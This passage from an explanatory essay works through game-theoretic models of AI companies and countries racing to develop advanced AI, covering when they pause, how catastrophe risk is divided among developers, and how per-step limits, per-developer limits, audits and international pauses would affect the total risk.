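and the hazard rate at frontier level t is 0.01t a year. The gain from development works out as 0.2 times the rival's share, because a firm can only win customers that the rival still has.

For firms that are level with each other, the gain is always 0.2 × 0.5, or 10% a year. The hazard reaches 10% at level 10, which is the upper bound. The monopolist's gain shrinks as it takes over the market, and it equals the hazard at about level 5.2, the lower bound, where the monopolist has 74% of the customers. The cumulative hazard up to level t is 0.005t², so the total probability of catastrophe is 12.7% at the lower bound and 39.3% at the upper bound.

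The proof of the upper bound works backwards from level 10:

1. Suppose one firm has already stopped, at level 10 or below. The other would gain at most 10% a year by going on, at a hazard of at least 10%, so it stops at once.
2. Suppose both are still developing at level 10. If one stops, the other sees this and stops too, by step 1. The firm that stopped first keeps half the market, and the danger is over.
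3. If that firm carries on instead, the best it can hope for is that its rival stays at level 10. By step 1, even that is worse than stopping, so neither firm goes past level 10.

The lower bound holds because the last firm to stop always has a rival at least as strong as the monopolist's. In the example, a stronger rival has more customers left for the firm to win. The two firms also can't stop together before level 5.2, because each would do better by going a little further once the other had stopped.

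Fudenberg and Koh also give a test for where the firms end up between the bounds. It asks whether a firm that stops first would do better to stop later, knowing that its rival will respond by going on for a while. In the example the answer is yes at every level below 10. So in every equilibrium both firms stop at exactly level 10, and the total is 39.3%. (This is a calculation from their condition, and the example is a borderline case. If the hazard rose any more slowly than 0.01 per level, one firm would stop first and the other would go further, though not as far as the new upper bound.)

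The firms gain nothing from taking this risk. The market stays the same size throughout, and each firm starts and ends with half of it. If they could have committed to stopping at the start, they would have made the same profits with no danger.

However, the racers stop sooner when the danger is greater. If the hazard rose twice as fast, at 0.02 per level, both would stop at level 5 and the total probability of catastrophe would fall to 22%. Research that halved the hazard from 0.02t to 0.01t would therefore raise the total from 22% to 39%. This is another case of risk compensation, here in a model that has no winner.

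The result depends on the assumption that stopping is both safe and permanent. In the July version of the paper, Fudenberg and Koh consider a hazard that stays at its highest level after everybody has stopped. Stopping then prevents only further increases in danger, and a firm stops when its gain falls to the yearly increase in the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard. Suppose the gain is 10%, the discount rate is 5% and the hazard rises by one percentage point a year. At a hazard of 2%, the ratio is 14%, so the firm stops. At a hazard of 10%, the ratio is 6.7%, so the firm carries on, because the danger it already faces leaves it with little to protect.

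If firms can resume development after stopping, the upper bound fails as well. Threats to resume can keep a race going beyond that bound, but they can also support an earlier stop.

### When a firm cannot tell that its rival has stopped

Step 2 of the proof requires a firm to notice at once when its rival stops. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the firm learns this only after a random delay. Until then, the rival that stopped keeps losing customers to the firm and still faces the hazard.

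They illustrate this with a different profit function. A year of a firm's own development raises its profits at a rate of 50%, and a year of its rival's lowers them at a rate of 25%. The discount rate is 10% and the hazard rate is 1 a year, so a race that never stopped would last one year on average. Measured in years of current profit, a firm can expect:

| Course of events | Value to the firm |
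|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| Both race for ever | 1.18 |
| The firm stops, and its rival never notices | 0.74 |

Both firms would like to stop together immediately. Whether one will stop alone depends on the average delay. If it is longer than 15 years, racing forever is an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. If it is shorter, the firms stop in finite time in every equilibrium.

Fifteen years is a very long delay for a race that would last about one year if neither firm stopped. At that delay, the rival has only a one in sixteen chance of noticing before a disaster, yet the firm is no worse off stopping alone, because survival is worth so much more than the race. With a hazard rate of 0.6 instead of 1, the critical delay falls to seven years, so stopping alone requires quicker detection to be worthwhile when the technology is less dangerous. In the market-share example, where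 the hazard grows without limit, no delay is long enough to make racing for ever an equilibrium. Slow detection therefore seems a fairly weak explanation for an endless race, at least between firms that trust each other to be rational.

Some delay remains even with faster detection. Each firm would rather stop second, since it gains customers while only its rival has stopped. Both may therefore keep going past the upper bound, each waiting for the other to stop first, in what game theorists call a war of attrition. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, with fast enough detection, the average overshoot is at most proportional to the average delay.

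Even a short delay in noticing that a rival has stopped carries some risk. Suppose one firm stops without warning, the other notices at rate ω, and the hazard rate of disaster stays constant at h until it does. By the ratio rule, the chance of disaster before the other firm notices is h/(h + ω). With a hazard rate of 1 a year and an average delay of one month, this chance is 7.7%.

### Doubts about the rival

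Now suppose each firm thinks the other may be a type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh call such a firm "crazy". Let p be the probability that a firm is rational.

Two rational firms can still stop, either together on a date that each expects or with one stopping first and hoping that the other follows. Faster detection of a stop makes it more attractive to stop first, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also undermines a joint stop, because a firm that doubts its rival can race past the agreed date and stop only after checking that the rival has stopped. Racing on adds danger, but only a little if detection is quick. If both firms reason this way, neither stops on the agreed date.

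At the values above and a p of about 8%, detection has these effects:

| Average delay | Behavior of two rational firms in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Over 2.3 years | Both stop at once, or both race for ever |
| 0.56 to 2.3 years | Both race for ever |
| Under 0.56 years | One can stop first and the other follow when it notices, and certain racing is no longer an equilibrium |

So cutting the delay from three years to one would destroy the only good equilibrium, in which both firms stop together. Cutting it again to a few months would not restore that equilibrium, because a firm would lose even less by checking on its rival. But a delay that short would make it worthwhile for one firm to stop first.

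The effect on behavior is striking, but it hardly changes the total probability of catastrophe in this example. A crazy firm keeps the frontier moving until a catastrophe occurs, so the race can end safely only if both firms are rational. The total probability is therefore at least 1 − p², which is 99.3% here. In the middle row of the table, it rises to 100%.

The effect is larger when the hazard is only slightly above the gain from development. With a hazard rate of 0.55, p at 55% and the other values unchanged, both firms race for ever in every equilibrium if the average delay is between about 2.8 and 3.4 years. With a longer delay, two rational firms can stop together, which gives a total of 70%. With a delay just under 2.8 years, one firm can stop first and the other follow, but disaster often happens before the second firm notices, so the total is about 88%. The total falls towards 70%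 as the delay gets shorter.

When p is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to never stop, and most of the remaining danger comes from the crazy type. Even with p at 90%, the total risk is at least 19%. Better monitoring can't reduce the risk from a crazy firm, because that firm would ignore whatever it learned.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, published the same month, Fudenberg and Koh ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them.

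Each of two firms chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The hazard rate is zero while the frontier is at or below the threshold. When the frontier is above the threshold, the hazard rate is positive and may rise with the distance between them. This is a state hazard, so it continues during a pause.

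Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own development at full speed, and β the rate at which its rival's development reduces them. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger by an effective hazard, the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it really is. For level firms that start on the threshold, there are three regions:

- **Only racing:** the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β).
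- **Racing or pacing:** it lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.
- **Only pacing:** it is above (1 − g)α.

The first boundary is the profit growth that each firm gives up when both slow from full speed to the speed of safety. If the hazard is below this boundary, racing is worth more than pacing. A firm can secure at least the value of the race by racing alone, so no promise to pace is credible.

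The second boundary is what a firm gives up by slowing down beside a rival that never slows. It is higher than the first because the rival keeps reducing the firm's profits. Above this boundary, a leader on the threshold gains by keeping to the speed of safety for a while, even if its rival won't reciprocate. The leader sets the frontier, so its restraint keeps both firms safe until the rival catches up. Racing at full speed in every situation is therefore no longer an equilibrium.

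Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Each firm may race simply because it expects the other to.

The outcome also depends on how far safety lags at the start. With α = 10%, β = 5%, g = 0.5, a discount rate of 8% and a constant hazard of 6% a year above the threshold, the race is in the pacing region. If safety starts five years behind two firms that are level with each other, they pause until it catches up, at a total risk of 26%. If it starts more than about 7.3 years behind, the same equilibrium strategies lead them to race forever, because the danger and lost growth from waiting would outweigh the benefit.

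### Disaster by a given date

The values above put the boundaries between the regions at 2.5% and 5% a year. For firms that start level on the safety threshold, the totals are:

| Hazard above the threshold | Equilibrium | By year 10 | By year 50 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | Racing | 18% | 63% | 100% |
| 4% a year | Racing | 33% | 86% | 100% |
| 4% a year | Pacing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
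| 6% a year | Pacing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a race may never stop, the probability of disaster by a given date is more informative than the eventual total in the last column. For an endless race, the eventual total is 100% whether the hazard is 2% or 0.02% a year, but the probability of disaster by year 50 is 63% in the first case and only 1% in the second.

It is also the quantity that Fudenberg and Koh can bound when firms may base their strategies on the whole history of the race. Such strategies allow many more equilibria than Markov strategies do, so finding each one and calculating its total is impractical. They instead use an argument with two parts.

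The first step is to find a payoff that each firm can guarantee itself in every equilibrium. A firm can guarantee itself a minimum payoff by racing. It can guarantee itself more by pausing, because its rival also wants to avoid a disaster and has its own reasons to hold back. Knowing that this higher guarantee will be available later, the other firm can safely pause earlier, which raises the guarantee again. Repeating the argument gives a sequence of guarantees that converges to a limit.

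Second, they calculate the most that the two firms could earn on average if the cumulative hazard reached z by date t. A larger z means lower expected profits. The largest z that still leaves room for both guarantees is the ceiling on the cumulative hazard, Λ(t), and so

Pr(disaster by date t) ≤ 1 − e^(−Λ(t)).

The improved guarantee is essential. The firms can get the basic guarantee by racing all the way, so it would rule out nothing on its own.

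If the guarantee were worth 80% of the most that the firms could earn, no equilibrium could have much more than a 20% chance of a very early disaster, because an immediate one would wipe out all their earnings. The bound is looser for later dates because firms discount the future, so a disaster in thirty years would cost them much less. The theorem applies when firms start level on the threshold, safety advances at more than half of full speed, and firms are rather impatient, with a discount rate above α.

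History-dependent strategies don't widen the range in which permanent pacing is possible. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, two firms can pace for ever exactly when pacing is worth at least as much to each as racing. They sustain it by threatening to race for ever if either stops pacing. But cooperating firms don't always choose the safest outcome. Fudenberg and Koh construct a case in which both firms earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

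### Hidden capabilities

AI companies usually have internal models more advanced than those they have released. Fudenberg and Koh add this to the pacing model by assuming that new capabilities become visible, profitable and dangerous only after a deployment lag. A firm can then speed up in secret. With a lag of L years, it builds a lead of (1 − g)L levels before its rival sees anything.

The firms can't sustain pacing at any lag if the effective hazard is below the first boundary, and they can sustain it at every lag if the hazard is above the second. If the hazard is between the two and never reaches the second boundary, they can sustain pacing only up to a critical lag.

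At the values used above, the critical lags are:

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | 9 months |
| 3% a year | 3.9 years |
| 4% a year | 15 years |

In this example, secrecy matters mainly when the danger is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. In that case, shortening the lag could turn a race that ends in disaster into one with zero cumulative probability of catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could commit to revealing internal progress, for instance by letting an independent evaluator such as METR work inside them. But joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so openness makes pacing possible without guaranteeing it.

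### When greater danger does not deter

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms hold back when the danger is great enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about the race to artificial general intelligence.

Tan's race ends with a single deployment. Let s be the chance that it is safe, V the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying and C the cost of a catastrophe to each racer. If the winner takes everything, the racers' expected payoffs are

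leader: sV − (1 − s)C − I

follower: −(1 − s)C.

A racer deploys once leading is worth more than following. The catastrophe term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels, and the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision. The condition for deploying becomes V > I/s.

With s = 90% and I = 1, a racer deploys once the prize is worth more than 1.1. If a catastrophe causes a loss of 100, deployment has a positive expected value only when the prize is worth more than 12.2. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where racers deploy despite a negative expected value. If the loss is 1,000, the top of the region rises to 112 while the bottom stays at 1.1.

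The size of the catastrophe cancels out, but its probability still matters a little, because a racer whose deployment is unsafe also loses the prize. If s, the probability that deployment is safe, falls from 90% to 50%, the prize has to be worth 2 instead of 1.1 before anyone deploys.

Greater danger can speed up deployment if each racer thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a racer believes it has a 90% chance of deploying safely and its rival has an 85% chance. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100, the racer expects to lose 10 if it deploys first and 15 if its rival does. The difference of 5 is more than the cost of deploying, so the racer would deploy even if the prize were worthless.

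Tan's conclusion differs from Fudenberg and Koh's because their models differ in what happens when a racer holds back. Tan assumes that somebody deploys at that moment anyway, so the follower faces the same risk of catastrophe as the leader, and the racer chooses only between going first and going second. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops at the upper bound causes its rival to stop too, so it chooses between danger and safety, and the risk of catastrophe affects its decision.

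Fudenberg and Koh get a result like Tan's when they remove that response. If the rival never notices and never stops, racing is worth more than stopping at any hazard rate, because the firm can't lower the hazard by stopping if its rival will keep it up regardless. In the monitoring example, racing was worth 1.18 and stopping 0.74. With a hazard rate ten times as high, racing is worth 0.102 and stopping 0.097.

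Tan makes a similar point about nuclear deterrence. If waiting preserves the peace, the follower's payoff is about zero, and the prize needed to justify a first strike rises with the damage war would cause. Tan also discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. In that model the players choose before the race begins, whereas Tan assumes the rival is already accelerating.

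The catastrophe term also stays in the calculation if a racer can avoid some of the cost by holding back. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each deploy an AI system immediately or test it first and deploy it later. A firm pays for part of any harm its own system causes, and a firm that waits pays nothing for harm caused by its rival's system. The first to deploy keeps a larger share of the market.

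Suppose tests always reveal an unsafe system, the firms' risks are independent, and they weigh both periods equally. Let an unsafe system cost a firm nine times what a safe one earns it in a period, and let a firm that deploys alone in the first period keep 90% of the market. The outcome then depends on the chance that each system is unsafe (calculated from the model's rules):

| Chance that each system is unsafe | First period |
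|---|---|
| 10% to 13% | Both deploy |
| 13% to 15.7% | Both deploy, or both wait |
| Above 15.7% | Both wait |

In all three rows, the firms would earn more in total by waiting. At 15%, the probability of disaster is 28% if both deploy, which is the chance that at least one system is unsafe, and zero if both wait and test. Just above 15.7%, the danger deters both firms. When tests are less reliable, Choi and colleagues find that firms may wait longer than is best for them jointly, because each hopes to learn from the other's deployment.

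Tan's conclusion therefore fits a racer that is sure its rival will deploy regardless and that would suffer equally either way. Some leaders of AI companies don't talk as if they were in that position. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. He answered, "I think so" (quoted by Fudenberg and Koh). Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

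Such statements are easy to make, and a firm that meant to race might say the same. But danger can deter a firm even if it isn't confident that its rival would also stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a hazard rate of 1, if the rival would notice a stop immediately, a firm gains by stopping first as long as it thinks there is at least a 5% chance that the rival would follow.

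## Several developers, one total: attributing and limiting the risk

Suppose a regulator holds each of five developers to a 2% risk of causing a catastrophe over the whole race. If their risks are independent, all five avoid it with probability 0.98⁵, so the cumulative probability of catastrophe is 9.6%. To keep the total at 2%, the regulator would have to hold each developer to 0.4%.

The total risk depends on how the individual risks are related. If each of five systems has a 2% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 2% when a shared hidden flaw means either all of them fail or none do, and 10% when no two can both fail.

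### Dividing the total between racers

By symmetry, each of the five developers accounts for a fifth of the 9.6%, or 1.92%. This is slightly less than a developer's own 2% because the 2% includes cases where another developer would have caused a disaster first and ended the race.

A racer's cause-specific share is the probability that this racer causes the disaster that ends the race. If λⱼ(t) is racer j's hazard rate and Λ(t) is the cumulative hazard from all racers up to time t, then

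share of racer j = ∫ e^(−Λ(t)) λⱼ(t) dt.

The first factor is the probability that nobody has yet caused a disaster, and the second is the rate at which racer j causes one if nobody has. The rates λⱼ of all racers sum to the total hazard rate, so the integrals sum to the cumulative catastrophe probability, 1 − e^(−Λ(T)), where T is the end of the race. The shares add up because every race that ends in disaster counts once, for the racer that caused it.

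Standalone probabilities, meaning the risk each racer would pose if it followed the same path alone, don't add up in this way. If A's is 75% and B's is 50%, they sum to 125%, but the true total is 1 − 0.25 × 0.5, or 87.5%. How that total divides between A and B depends on when each of them is dangerous:

| Timing of the danger | A's share | B's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both throughout, in constant proportion | 58.3% | 29.2% | 87.5% |
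| All of A's first | 75% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| All of B's first | 37.5% | 50% | 87.5% |

A racer's share is also a poor guide to how much the total would fall if that racer dropped out. In the top row, removing A would lower the total by 37.5 points, less than A's share of 58.3, because B would then cause some of the disasters that A would have caused first.

### Three labs and one hazard

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI labs racing through what he calls the takeoff period. It begins with an AI that automates software engineering for machine learning, and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 between these two milestones. The hazard rate per month is

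λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S),

where h(F) is the state hazard, k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability, speed is the rate at which F rises, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. In the baseline, S grows by 0.086 a month, so an extra year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been.

At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of catastrophe. The 75% is a scenario assumption from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), in which a group of forecasters describe themselves as highly uncertain and offer the numbers "for the sake of example".

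A 75% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. Gan assumes that half of this total is state hazard and half is step hazard, and that three quarters of the total falls in the upper half of the capability range, which the labs cross in the last three months. The hazard therefore averages about 2% a month for the first 15 months and 35% a month after that. Each lab contributes a third of the total hazard, which gives it a standalone probability of 37% and a cause-specific share of 25 percentage points of the 75%.

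### Why the labs go so fast

Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research and never changes it. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest serves customers. Faster labs are more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three labs.

Let V be the amount by which the total cumulative hazard would fall if every lab took one month longer. A lab that delays alone reduces the hazard by only V/3. The delay lowers that lab's expected payoff by 0.25% through discounting and by about 2.5% through worse odds of winning the prize. The lab therefore accepts another month only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, so V must be at least 8.3%.

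A common rule slows all three labs equally. Their odds of winning don't change, and the hazard falls by all of V, so together they gain from another month whenever V is at least 0.25%.

The two forces that drive the race are the contest for the prize and the fact that each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds to the total. Gan removes them separately and together:

| Case | Computing power for research | Takeoff period | Total |
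|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each lab counts all of its own hazard | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

(The 37 months are a calculation from the paper's formula.)

Gan calibrates the model to produce the top row, setting the prize's sensitivity to speed so that racing labs choose 50%. At that sensitivity, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The other rows follow from the model.

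The 69-point gap between racing and the common rule comes from the contest and from labs counting only part of their hazard. The contest's share depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap. If each lab is first made to count all of its hazard, removing the contest closes only 39% of the original gap. The average is 65%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other, as a lab that counts a third of its hazard needs a V three times as large to give up the same chance at the prize.

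Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, a figure that a forecasting group called Samotsvety gave for an AI takeover by 2100:

| | 75% at full speed | 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Total under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Contest's part of the gap, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's part of the gap, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

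So the contest explains most of the gap only if the danger is high. In the lower-danger case, the uncounted hazard explains slightly more of the gap, on average, than the contest does.

The common rule's benefit comes largely from a very long delay. If the rule could add at most 12 months, the best version would still leave a 47% probability of catastrophe.

In the baseline, the industry's hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs, so extra labs affect the total risk only by changing incentives. Even so, the total risk is 53% with two racing labs and 81% with four or five. In the opening example, by contrast, each of the five developers adds its own danger.

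### Where the fit fails

Under some conditions, no sensitivity of the prize to speed makes racing labs choose 50% research:

- The full-speed takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months.
- The probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%.
- State hazard makes up more than about 79% of the danger.
- A 12-month pause would leave the probability of catastrophe above about 49%, instead of the 40% that Gan assumes.

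The limit on the takeoff period matters in practice because, according to Gan, the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period range from 9 to 18 months. A shorter period concentrates the same danger in fewer months, so rushing avoids more state hazard and another month of delay is worth less. In Gan's model, with a nine-month period and the baseline sensitivity to speed, the labs put everything except the safety share into research, and the total risk is 77%.

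Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10%, below the 11.8% limit. Respondents weren't asked to assume a full-speed takeoff, so the model's figure should probably be higher. But at a probability that low, discounting and the uncounted hazard would push labs past 50% even without a prize.

These failures don't show that competition is harmless. Removing the contest first, with the sensitivity held fixed, closes about 91% of the gap for every takeoff period that Gan tests, from 9 to 36 months.

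The rate of safety learning is more doubtful. If safety knowledge didn't grow, delay would only add exposure, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. Gan derives the rate from the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation could cut the risk from 75% to about 40%, and assumes that a 12-month pause would have the same effect. The large benefit of slowing down therefore depends on a second number from the same illustrative example.

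### When a rival country keeps racing

*Agreements Have a Clock* adds a second country that starts six months behind and builds up safety knowledge half as fast. At first, this follower gets 81% of its progress from methods that spread from the leader. In the baseline, the danger from both countries ends when either completes the takeoff period.

The leading country can impose a monthly risk ceiling by slowing its development just enough to keep its hazard rate at or below the ceiling and moving the freed computing power to safety research. The leader's probability of catastrophe, considered alone, falls from 75% to 65%, but with the follower racing, the global probability rises from 80% to 97%.

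The reason is that the ceiling slows the leader late in the takeoff period:

1. The hazard is low at first, so the leader advances with little restriction.
2. It slows down at high capability, where the hazard would otherwise exceed the ceiling.
3. The follower keeps going and draws close. The time it would need to catch a halted leader starts at 12 months and falls to 1.5 months at its lowest, compared with 9.9 in an unrestricted race.
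4. The follower now has highly capable systems, less safety knowledge and no ceiling, and the leader takes longer to finish and end the danger.

The leader's cause-specific share falls from 67% to 49%, while the follower's rises from 13% to 47%. The change is clearer in the follower's standalone probability, which is its chance of causing a disaster before the leader finishes. This must be about 20% for the global probability to be 80% when the leader's own is 75%, and it rises to about 91% under the ceiling. The follower's share is only 47% because the leader often causes a disaster first.

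Other restrictions on the leader have very different effects. The last column below shows the results without the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both.

| Leader's policy | Global total | Leader's share | Follower's share | Total if both must finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Only older AI models may do AI research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
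| 5% research, 25% safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |

(Some shares don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

The fixed shares of 5% and 25% spread the delay over the whole period instead of concentrating it at dangerous levels. But a leader can still slow down too much under this policy. If the leader puts only 0.85% into research, just enough to stay ahead, its share falls to 4% and the follower's rises to 64%.

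The harm from the ceiling depends on what happens after the leader finishes. If the follower's danger continues until it finishes too, the total risk is 99% with or without the ceiling, so the ceiling makes almost no difference. Gan's model also assumes that the follower never changes its plans in response to the leader's restraint. The result is good evidence that a limit on one country can backfire, but not a reliable estimate of how likely that is.

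### Limiting each step

*People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan for AI labs to agree on these limits, which would change over time, with safeguards required before each step up.

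The case for limiting each step is that a new level of capability may bring dangers that nobody has tested for. A developer can check its safeguards before moving to that level, and nobody has to predict the risk of the whole race.

A limit on the risk of each step doesn't limit the total risk unless it accounts for the number of steps. Suppose five developers each take ten steps, with an independent 2% risk of catastrophe each time. The total risk is 64%, even though every developer obeys a 2% limit. If only the first developer to take each step adds risk, the total is 18%.

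A limit that started at 2% and halved at every threshold would keep one developer's total risk below 4%, but five independent developers would still have a combined risk of about 18%.

Risk also accumulates in the time between steps. In Gan's baseline, eliminating all step hazard without changing the speed would still leave a 50% probability of catastrophe from state hazard. Safeguards that keep working after a threshold could reduce state hazard too, so the proposal's effect depends heavily on whether "sufficient" safeguards must cover continued use.

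In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the OpenAI statement, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". This criticism is too strong if developers must stop when they can't demonstrate adequate safeguards, but it is fair if the thresholds move whenever someone is ready to cross them.

Gan's papers don't model this proposal. If the checks delayed every lab equally, they would work somewhat like his common rule. If labs could pass them without slowing down, each lab would still gain as much from speed as it would without the checks.

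### Limiting each developer

The AI Futures Project proposes a limit on each company's risk over time. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the existential risk from a company's planned operations, and the government would require that risk to stay below a threshold. The assessors would have to make these estimates in advance, since regulators can't learn from an irreversible disaster.

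In the example Gan's numbers come from, this system cuts the risk from 75% to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. With three companies, the forecasters put the average permitted risk at roughly 1% per company per month.

That monthly figure produces very different totals depending on the length of the race and the number of companies:

| Companies at 1% a month | Takeoff period | Total |
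|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 months | 17% |
| 3 | 18 months | 42% |
| 4 | 18 months | 52% |
| 3 | 30 months | 60% |

The 1% figure therefore fits the 40% target only if the takeoff period still lasts about 18 months. If companies complied by extending that period to 30 months, their average risk would have to be below 0.57% a month.

This approach still has advantages over a simple speed limit. A company could stay below the threshold by using safer but less efficient methods, monitoring its systems more closely or withdrawing a model that it caught misbehaving. It would slow down only where doing so reduced risk. The forecasters also prefer delays to come late in the takeoff period, when the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with safety research.

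The fixed allocation of 5% to research and 25% to safety is very close to another of the AI Futures Project's proposals. The forecasters consider that proposal worse than a well-run risk threshold because it gains most of its time at low capability. Gan's result with two countries directly challenges that preference. In Gan's model with a racing follower, the total probability of catastrophe is 41% under the fixed allocation and 97% under the ceiling.

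The forecasters anticipated part of this problem. They warn that slowing down early may be better if rivals can easily steal or copy the leader's models, and that short-term risk assessments may miss such effects. They would also loosen the threshold if China sped up. But they think China might adopt similar rules, which Gan's fixed follower cannot do.

Measurement is another weakness, because companies would press assessors for low estimates and a hostile government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked. Even if the risk were measured accurately, a 1% monthly limit would be far looser than aviation standards. American regulators limit the chance of a catastrophic aircraft failure to one in a billion per flight hour.

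### Audits without a speed limit

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on audits rather than a numerical limit. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed the voluntary agreement in September 2026. Each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee.

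The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. The accord could lower the total by making labs do more safety research, but they would offset some of the benefit. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, racing labs would put all their remaining computing power into capability research, and the total would fall from 75% to 53.6%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the total would be 4.1%.

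If audits instead made safety research 25% more productive and the labs kept their original speed, the total would fall to 63%. But the labs would speed up, so the total would fall only to 66%. This is risk compensation again, and it cancels about a quarter of the gain.

The model leaves out the most direct benefit of an audit, which is finding a dangerous system in time to stop it. If audits halved the hazard at every moment and the labs didn't speed up, the total would fall from 75% to 50%. Gan's calculation doesn't rule out an effect that large, because he doesn't model how well monitoring works.

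The accord could also make stricter rules easier to introduce. A risk threshold needs outside assessors with access to the companies. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the framework binding. Gan points out that a law requiring the same audits would still let every company choose its speed.

### Limiting the total

To limit the total directly, a regulator would have to set one budget for the cumulative hazard and divide it among all developers over the whole race. A 40% limit gives a budget of 0.51. Three companies taking 30 months could each use 0.57% a month, and if a fourth joined, each company's allowance would fall to 0.43%. Companies already in the race would probably object, but without that reduction, new entrants would raise the total.

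Gan's common rule sets the same research share for every lab, so no one has to measure each lab's risk, but it has to bind all of them. If only one lab adopts the 0.06% share, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the total risk falls only to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve, and nearly all the remaining hazard comes from the two unrestricted labs.

Labs could in theory also reach the slower pace without a rule on research shares, by publishing every capability finding immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would take account of the full hazard its research created. But in practice labs would keep some findings private or publish them late, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

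A domestic rule can't limit the total global risk while another country races, but an agreement between countries could. In Gan's two-country model, a 24-month pause by both, with continued safety research, lowers the total risk from 80% to 7%. That figure assumes that neither side cheats and that the first country to finish ends the danger from both. If the danger from the second country continues until it finishes too, the total is 79%.

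Such a pause also becomes harder to enforce as computing power grows. A follower that secretly resumed development at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch the leader, but one that resumed two years later would need only 5.7 months. Inspectors would have less time to discover the breach, so deterring it would require more monitoring. After month 18.9 in Gan's example, the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement viable until at least month 31.8. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so negotiators can't use these dates to estimate how long a real agreement would last.
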